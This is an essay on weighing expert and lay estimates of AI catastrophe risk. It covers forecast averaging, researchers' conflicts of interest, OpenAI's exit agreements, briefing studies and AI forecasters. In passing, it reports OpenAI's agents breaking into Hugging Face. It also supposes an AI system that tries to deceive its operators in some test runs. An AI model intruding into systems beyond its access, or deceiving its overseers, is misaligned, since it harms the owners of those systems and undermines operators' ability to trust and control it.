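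The panel also disagreed about which risks mattered most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of the experts' lists of their top three concerns. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists.

### What disagreement implies about accuracy

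Disagreement among experts sets a minimum on their average error. Suppose half of them put the risk of extinction at 1% and half at 50%. If the right figure is 1%, the first half are right and the second half are 49 points too high, an average error of 24.5 points. If it is 10%, the errors are 9 and 40 points, and the average is again 24.5. The average is the same for every figure between 1% and 50% and larger outside that range, so we know the experts are off by at least 24.5 points on average, even without knowing the right figure.

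In the 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 25% or more, while 49% put it below 10%. The first group is too high by at least 15 points if the right figure is 10% or lower, and the second is too low by more than 15 points if it is 25% or higher.

This reasoning assumes that the available evidence supports one right probability for everyone. People with different evidence can reasonably give different probabilities, as two doctors might if only one has seen a scan. Some company staff have evidence that others lack, but this is unlikely to explain why academics who read the same papers give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

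Experts who disagree can still be useful together. Suppose three of them give an event chances of 5%, 20% and 65%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.9025, 0.64 and 0.1225, with a mean of 0.555. Their average forecast is 30%, which has a squared error of 0.49. The difference of 0.065 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, which measures how far they lie from their own average. This is always so. With *N* forecasts *pₙ*, an average forecast *p̄* and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0,

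$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the mean squared error of the individual experts. The first term on the right is the squared error of their average forecast, and the second is the variance of their forecasts. If the event does not happen, the experts' mean squared error is 0.155 and the average forecast's squared error is 0.09, which is again lower by 0.065.

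The variance cannot be negative, so the average forecast is never worse than the experts' mean score, and its lead grows as they disagree more. But disagreement does not make the average accurate. Averaging protects against trusting the wrong expert, but it can be less accurate than following the right one. In the example with 1% and 50%, the average is 25.5%. If the right figure is 10%, the average is 15.5 points too high, while the experts are off by a mean of 24.5 points. If the right figure is 1%, the average is 24.5 points too high, while half the experts are exactly right.

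### Whether laypeople are level with specialists

Disagreement among experts shows that a question is difficult, but not that laypeople's views are as good as theirs. It sets a minimum for the experts' average error and leaves open how wrong everybody else is. If the right figure is 10%, experts split evenly between 1% and 50% would be off by 24.5 percentage points on average, while laypeople split evenly between 0% and 90% would be off by 45.

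Laypeople's estimates of extinction risk are no steadier than specialists'. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages changed the median estimate far more than any rewording AI Impacts tried on researchers, although the two tests varied the wording in different ways.

Disagreement does weaken the claim that the public should simply accept what specialists say about the risk, because specialists don't all say the same thing. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a future in which AI developed faster than it does now, 34% about one with slower development and 29% about one with the present pace. They agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. A citizen can defer to that majority, but on the size of the risk she has to decide which specialists to believe or how to combine their views.

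Combining the experts' estimates takes less expertise than judging the risk from scratch. A citizens' panel that heard the three experts above and adopted their average would score better than the typical expert among them, even if its members had no insight of their own. The accuracy would come from the experts, so the result would not show how well laypeople judge unaided. The average would also depend on which experts were invited. Without the expert who said 65%, it would be 12.5%, and without the one who said 5%, it would be 42.5%.

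Adding laypeople's estimates could improve such an average even if those estimates are no more accurate than the experts'. If the right figure is 20%, the three experts' average of 30% is ten points too high. A lay average of 10% would be ten points too low, and giving the two equal weight would produce 20%. But a lay average of 80% would raise the combined figure to 55%. Nobody knows whether the experts' estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low, so nobody can tell in advance whether adding lay estimates would help.

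## Financial and career interests of AI experts

Many AI specialists earn their living from the technology, own part of a company that sells it, or depend on grants from people with strong views about it. If these interests affect what specialists believe or are willing to say, they could offset some of the advantage of knowing more. An interest that most experts share can also lead them to the same error, which averaging their estimates would not remove.

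### Reasons to play the risk down

Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in company shares, so they lose money if the company's next model turns out to be too dangerous to sell. This can affect their judgment even if they are honest. People check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, so a researcher with a large stake may look harder for flaws in an alarming test result than in a reassuring one.

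Companies can also influence research they don't control by choosing what to fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, American cigarette makers financed a research council, which boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, such as research on the basic biology of cancer. The industry also looked for research linking lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Scientists could do honest work with this money, but the funding as a whole drew scientists away from research that threatened cigarette sales.

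An AI company could likewise fund a lot of good research while leaving the most awkward questions unfunded. Academics who need money would have a reason to choose topics the company likes, even if it never told them to. Abdalla and Abdalla stress that they can't show that technology companies intend this. The tobacco companies' motives became public only when lawsuits uncovered their internal documents.

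A company has more direct control over what its own researchers publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about research on certain topics. Readers of the papers could not tell what the researchers had left out.

### Reasons to play it up

Other interests push experts to exaggerate the danger. A chief executive who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the company's product will be extraordinarily capable. In its LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Persuading the public to expect rapid progress therefore makes AI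 look more dangerous as well as more profitable.

Large companies may also gain from strict safety rules. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.5% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million can't afford it. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics accused him of trying to keep competitors out. The proposal alone can't show whether the critics were right, because someone who sincerely feared the technology might have asked for the same thing.

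AI safety researchers also have financial and career interests. Many depend on a few donors who give because they think the risk is high, and a researcher who concluded that it was negligible would have trouble justifying the next grant. One of these donors, Open Philanthropy, funded the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters. Murphy and colleagues disclose that it also supported LEAP. Journalists and publishers also tend to be more interested in warnings than in predictions that little will happen.

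University researchers may feel pressure to sound sceptical. In the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025, a company researcher said academics feared losing funding if they discussed AI systems that improve themselves. A PhD student said raising the subject could get a person mocked as a crackpot, and a professor said academics who don't criticise come across as not knowing enough.

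When people choose jobs that fit their existing views, the result can look the same as bias caused by the job. Company staff told Field and colleagues that strong believers in AI often leave universities for the leading companies. Researchers could separate the two effects by questioning the same people before and after they change employers, but nobody appears to have done so for AI risk.

### Financial ties and measured bias

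Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of research faculty in four leading computer science departments (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto) for financial ties to 14 technology companies. The table covers only professors whose websites gave enough information. "Any tie" includes support during a doctorate and any past job, internship or consultancy.

| Faculty | Direct research funding or award | Any tie |
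|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had direct funding than AI researchers in general, so there is no sign that the companies singled them out. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish whether 118 of the 267 professors had received direct funding, so the share who had could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. They also acknowledge that four rich departments in 2020 may not represent the rest of the field.

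They found similar ties among the people who lead public discussion of AI ethics. Ten of the 17 commentaries on AI and society that they found in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present tie. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser from these companies. The exception was a workshop about financial services, whose organisers included four heads of AI from big banks.

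These counts show how many researchers might be biased, but not whether they are. Measuring bias would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compares manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

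Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can affect a result, including how they frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak competitor. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they have good reason to think will work, which would raise the success rate without any bias, although the Cochrane reviewers do think the industry is biased.

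A bias of this size would be small compared with the disagreement among AI researchers. Lowering a 5% estimate of extinction risk by the same proportion would give about 4%, whereas individual researchers' estimates range from almost zero to 99%. The comparison is loose, because Cochrane measured how often studies had favourable results, not how far interests shift probability estimates. Interests could also distort forecasts of AI catastrophe more than drug trials, because the forecasts depend more on judgement, while a trial produces data that limit what its sponsor can claim.

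### Professions and company leaders in LEAP

If money strongly influenced forecasts, people who work in the AI industry should give different answers from economists and policy researchers, who usually have less to gain. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals, two groups at a time, on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the professions agreed. The comparisons overlap, so the extra 12 are only weak evidence of a real difference.

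This result counts against a large bias from working in the industry, but it has limits. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Murphy and colleagues caution that comparisons between such small groups can miss real differences. The test also can't detect an interest that all four professions share, such as having built a career on the importance of AI. It covers forecasts of progress, and the institute's summary of its survey on catastrophes groups all experts together, so neither shows whether industry staff think the risk is lower than other experts do.

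The heads of AI companies have forecast much faster progress than LEAP's expert panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was five to ten years away. The panel's median expert, asked in spring 2026, forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the Forecasting Research Institute required an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But Amodei and the panel also disagreed about jobs. He suggested in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

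The leaders may be promoting their companies, but they may also have founded them because they expected fast progress, or they may know something the panel doesn't. Their incentives certainly differ from the panel's. LEAP pays its members more for accurate forecasts, whereas a chief executive can attract investment by predicting an early date and loses little if the prediction is wrong. One participant in the 2025 interviews, a start-up founder, said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

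In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He was probably wrong, since fewer than a quarter of AI researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought that even AGI existed. But LEAP's experts have already underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, so a forecaster who stands to gain from fast progress can still be closer to the truth than one who does not.

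### What insiders know

People at AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, an internal model six months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long.

This experience seems to affect how staff see the future. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments that progress would stall proved wrong. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. LEAP found no such difference between professions, perhaps because its questions were about progress in general and it included few people from the leading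 companies.

Other experts rely on what the companies tell them. When LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, those who gave high forecasts most often cited a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. Most panellists who gave low forecasts did not mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk, according to Murphy and colleagues.

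Outsiders may see even less in future. Field and colleagues state in their summary that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. In their detailed results, however, only ten of the 20 researchers who answered clearly expected companies to keep such systems internal, while four expected public release and six gave mixed answers.

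The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company that releases its best system also helps its competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned limited computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research. But participants in ten also mentioned the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors, which would favour release. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues also used Claude, a model made by one of the companies in question, to sort the answers into categories.

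Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for a time in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some LEAP panellists took this as evidence that AI had become dangerous. Withholding a product costs money, which makes the warning more credible, but it also advertises how powerful the product is.

### How far to believe a warning or a reassurance

Insiders can give listeners evidence that nobody else can, but listeners who accept everything insiders say will also absorb their biases. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability given new evidence, helps listeners decide how much weight to give insiders' claims.

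Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous flaw. An employee who has seen the tests then either warns or reassures the public. If the employee's pay depends on sales, they might warn 30% of the time when there is a flaw and 1% of the time when there is none. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have a flaw, and the employee would warn about 60 of those and about 8 of the 800 safe ones. Since 60 of the 68 warnings would be correct, a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 88%. Since 140 of the 932 reassurances would be about systems with a flaw, a reassurance should lower it only to 15%.

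The table compares this employee with two others. All the figures for how often they warn are invented.

| Employee | Warns if there is a flaw | Warns if there is none | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Gains from reassuring | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Can gain from either | 50% | 25% | 33% | 14% |

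Reassurance from the employee whose pay depends on sales lowers the listener's estimate only from 20% to 15%, because this employee would usually reassure people whatever the tests found. A warning from the same employee raises the estimate from 20% to 88%, slightly more than a warning from someone with no stake.

If the employee can also gain from warnings, through attention, investment or grants, a warning raises the estimate only to 33%. People will therefore sometimes overreact if they assume that every warning from inside an AI company goes against the speaker's interests. It is also a mistake to dismiss all such warnings as marketing, since even a warning from this employee should raise the estimate by more than half.

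A sincere warning can also be wrong. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 0.2% chance of sincerely but mistakenly warning the public in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one mistaken warning that year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. One employee's warning is therefore weak evidence until the listener knows what that employee saw. Several warnings are stronger evidence, but less so if they all come from people who read the same test report.

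### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

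Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he also said that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. OpenAI soon promised former staff, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the ban on criticizing the company. A commenter in an online discussion, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that this wording allowed exceptions, perhaps for well-known safety researchers, and that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

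The terms could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a serious problem, and that a researcher who leaves would know about any such problem. They would speak out about it half the time without the agreement, but only one time in ten with it. If there is no problem, they say nothing. Their silence should then lower an observer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 11% without the agreement, but only to 18% with it. People who took former employees' silence as a good sign before May 2024 were therefore giving it too much weight, and the secrecy of the agreement kept them from finding out.

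Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI had not yet changed its terms, so he had good reason to expect the loss. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant his warnings, but weaker evidence that they were correct, because he was already worried about AI before he joined OpenAI. The resignation also made him much better known, but the amount he expected to lose makes publicity an unlikely motive.

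In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent organisations. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

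Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous. They gained no publicity, so self-promotion is an unlikely motive, but readers could not check what they knew. The letter is good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak freely, but it disclosed no unpublished test results and gave the public little new information about how large the risk was.

### Disclosure and outside evaluators

To help listeners judge which incentives apply to them, AI experts would have to disclose any equity, past and present funders, and agreements that limit what they may say. Listeners still wouldn't know how far these interests had changed the experts' views. Abdalla and Abdalla report that public health researchers regard disclosure only as a sign that a problem exists, and favour ending, or at least severely limiting, financial relationships between researchers and industry. A strict version of this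 rule in AI would exclude most of the people who have worked on the most capable systems.

More openness about methods may not remove the bias either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol (the detailed study plan) and in 84% of those without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that publishing a protocol made favourable results less common. A published protocol lets others check whether researchers kept to their plan, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a question likely to produce a favourable result.

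Outside evaluators can examine the evidence independently, which disclosure alone doesn't achieve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated, so the public did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. If evaluators can test a system before its release and publish what they find, people have less need to guess whether an employee would have warned them. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of greater transparency, although they disagreed about fixed limits on AI development.

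Evaluators still need the company's cooperation, unless the law gives them access. A company that chooses which systems they see, or can end the arrangement after a bad report, keeps some influence over their findings. Evaluators also have a reason to reassure if the company pays them, or to find danger if their money comes from donors who worry about AI.

Even a fully independent evaluator can establish only what a system does in tests. They might find that it tries to deceive its operators in three runs out of a hundred, and other evaluators could repeat the test. But estimating the probability of catastrophe from that result takes judgement, which financial or career interests can bias.

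## What laypeople gain from being informed

A briefing can make a layperson's estimate of AI risk more accurate, or it can simply move the estimate towards the view of whoever gave the briefing. Comparing people's answers before and after a briefing shows how much the answers changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

### Before any briefing

The American public is more worried about AI than experts are. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. The Pew Research Center surveyed both groups between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Just over half of the public (51%) said they were more concerned than excited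 about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

Experts and the public can differ in how concerned they are without either group being mistaken. Two people can expect the same future and feel differently about it, or AI may affect them differently. In the same surveys, 76% of the experts but only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally. Both groups could be right. About three quarters of each group expected cashiers' jobs to decline, and people who work on AI are better placed to profit from it than cashiers are.

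The experts' optimism also depended partly on the sample having more men than women. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. Pew did not weight the experts' answers. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%.

Some of the answers were predictions that no one can check until the 2040s. The public was more likely than the experts to think AI would reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years (64% against 39%), but less likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (33% against 62%). On other subjects the groups hardly differed. For example, 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, and most people in both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much.

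People who worry more about AI don't always give higher estimates of disaster. In LEAP, the public gave a lower probability than experts did to AI causing many deaths or huge economic damage. After a good briefing, someone might therefore worry less about AI in daily life but more about a catastrophe.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the case for alarm in a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human data.

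About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the median could only move by a whole band. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

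People who said they knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relationship to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, the less familiar tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar. It is reasonable for newcomers' estimates to change more, since they have more to learn, but the event tended to take them past the estimates of people who had already studied the arguments, rather than into line with them. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour with a single speaker.

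The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates given the same statement in a 2024 survey. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so the speaker was measuring the effect of his own talk. They acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. The study had no comparison group. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, and ten is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion about experts.

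Even a better-designed survey of this kind couldn't measure accuracy. If the right figure was 90%, the audience's mean estimate moved closer to it, from about 40 points too low to 33. If the right figure was 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean moved further away, from about 46 points too high to 52. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

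An experiment could test how much laypeople's estimates of AI risk depend on the speaker by randomly assigning people to hear the case for alarm, the case against it, or both in either order. Those who heard both were probably weighing the arguments if they reached similar estimates in either order, but probably not if they mostly agreed with whoever spoke last.

### Choosing between rival experts

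Members of a citizens' panel would normally hear witnesses who disagree, and would have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can do this reasonably when she has no opinion on the subject, or none she trusts. Jurors have a similar problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. They didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

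Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that in a lasting dispute, a novice would need expertise to use any of these properly.

Novices usually can't check technical claims, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater can answer every objection without being right. Asking for written answers would reduce the advantage of fluent speakers. On AI risk, laypeople can assess some of the argument directly, because it also concerns how companies and governments behave. But even a good debate may have no clear winner. In the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, each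 side learned to state the other's best arguments, but hardly anyone was persuaded.

**Agreement.** How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on how independent that expert is. Let *X* mean that the first expert asserts a claim, *Y* that the second does, and *H* that the claim is true. Goldman measures the strength of their combined testimony by the likelihood ratio, which can be written as

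$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X\text{ and }H)}{P(Y\mid X\text{ and not }H)}$$

Suppose a novice thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. One expert would call it dangerous 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. This expert's warning is therefore four times as likely if the system is dangerous, and it should raise the novice's estimate to 50%. A warning from an equally reliable but fully independent second expert should raise it to 80%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the second warning adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption.

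AI safety researchers often read the same essays and depend on the same donors, so a warning signed by a hundred of them is weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The same applies to sceptics who learned their doubts from one another. But Levy points out that scientists have to rely on each other's work, and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much. A lay panel can at least ask each witness which evidence they have examined themselves.

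Credentials help a panel exclude people who don't understand the technology, but not choose among those who do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. It was for their work on neural networks, not for skill at forecasting catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero.

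Goldman thinks novices can often find out about experts' interests, and that if only one of two experts has an obvious bias, it makes sense to trust the other more. Experts on AI risk are harder to separate this way, because many have shares, grants or reputations at stake on one side or the other. Goldman adds that novices have particular trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. A panel could check forecasts of AI capabilities in the same way, by asking each witness for predictions they published several years ago and seeing which ones came true.

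Track records are therefore a good way to choose between experts who disagree about how fast AI will improve. They are less helpful on extinction, because experts can dispute whether past successes are relevant, and Levy says they often do. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no relationship to how worried they were about the long run.

Levy concludes that people use these criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. He compares novices who choose between experts to scholars who judge questions outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. By that standard, a machine-learning researcher who predicts how Congress would react to an AI accident is also trespassing. Levy also accepts that choosing between competing answers may take less expertise than working out an answer.

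Levy's objection applies most strongly to a person alone with a search engine, trying to follow a dispute in which some participants are lying. A panel can call witnesses back, ask for documents and have someone check a disputed fact. That should help it detect bad arguments and undisclosed interests. It would still have trouble deciding between two honest, well-qualified witnesses if one put the risk at 1% and the other at 20%.

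### What training and teamwork add

Forecasting research gives better evidence of whether laypeople can become more accurate, because the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, answering questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in online teams.

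The table gives the average Brier scores for the second year. Lower scores are better, and on this version of the scale someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. The columns divide the forecasts by when people made them, from a question's first week to its last. The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, whom the project put in special teams.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
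|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, trained teams closed only about 30% of the gap between untrained people working alone and superforecasters, compared with about 55% in the middle two weeks. Teams did well near the end partly because members could share news articles about what was happening. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 is more like a first-week forecast, since the decisive news hasn't arrived yet.

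Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through four years of tournaments. Forecasters who received less than an hour of it had Brier scores 6–11% better than those who received none. They regard this as a minimum, because longer training might do more. Practice and greater cognitive ability also helped.

The training taught people to average several estimates, extend trends and avoid overconfidence. It also taught them to start from base rates, which Chang and colleagues illustrate with Iraq. At the time of the 2003 invasion, about 13% of the world's countries and 17% of those in the Middle East had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These figures couldn't settle whether Iraq had such weapons, but they should have made analysts who were nearly certain of it stop and think.

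A citizens' panel might gain less than these volunteers did. The project accepted only people with a degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education. They also had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. But people less practiced with probabilities may have more to learn from basic training.

How much the training helps also depends on the subject. AI catastrophe has no clear base rate, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that starting from base rates, which works well in most fields, may be one reason good forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Extending recent trends, which the training also teaches, has worked better. The training would probably help laypeople predict what AI will be able to do next year, but there is less reason to expect it to help them estimate the risk of extinction.

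None of these results measures how a briefing on AI affects the accuracy of forecasts about AI. The Good Judgment Project covered geopolitics, the Harvard survey covered only outcomes that nobody can score yet, and the XPT's public sample apparently received no briefing. Researchers could test the effect by briefing a random half of a group of citizens and comparing the accuracy of both halves with that of specialists in forecasting AI results due within a year.

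### Help from AI forecasters

Laypeople may not need to become good forecasters if they can consult an AI system that already forecasts well. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that one of these systems, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

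But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it estimates how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of why superforecasters do well. It also suggests that the AI systems may be copying market prices. When GPT-4.5, an earlier model, was given the prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its 2024 comparison is becoming less reliable.

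Contests against people also suggest that the gap has almost closed. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast events due by May. A team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, Metaculus had measured a lead of about 20 points. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

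For a citizens' panel, the low price of AI forecasts may matter as much as their accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A panel could use such a system to check a witness's claim that a bill will pass this year, or that companies will soon face new limits on building data centres. AI specialists have no particular advantage on political questions like these.

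AI forecasters are less reliable when forecasting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that earlier in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and counts this among their failures. Telling the system to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said it then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what rapid progress would lead to. Their forecasts of events many years away are also largely untested, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

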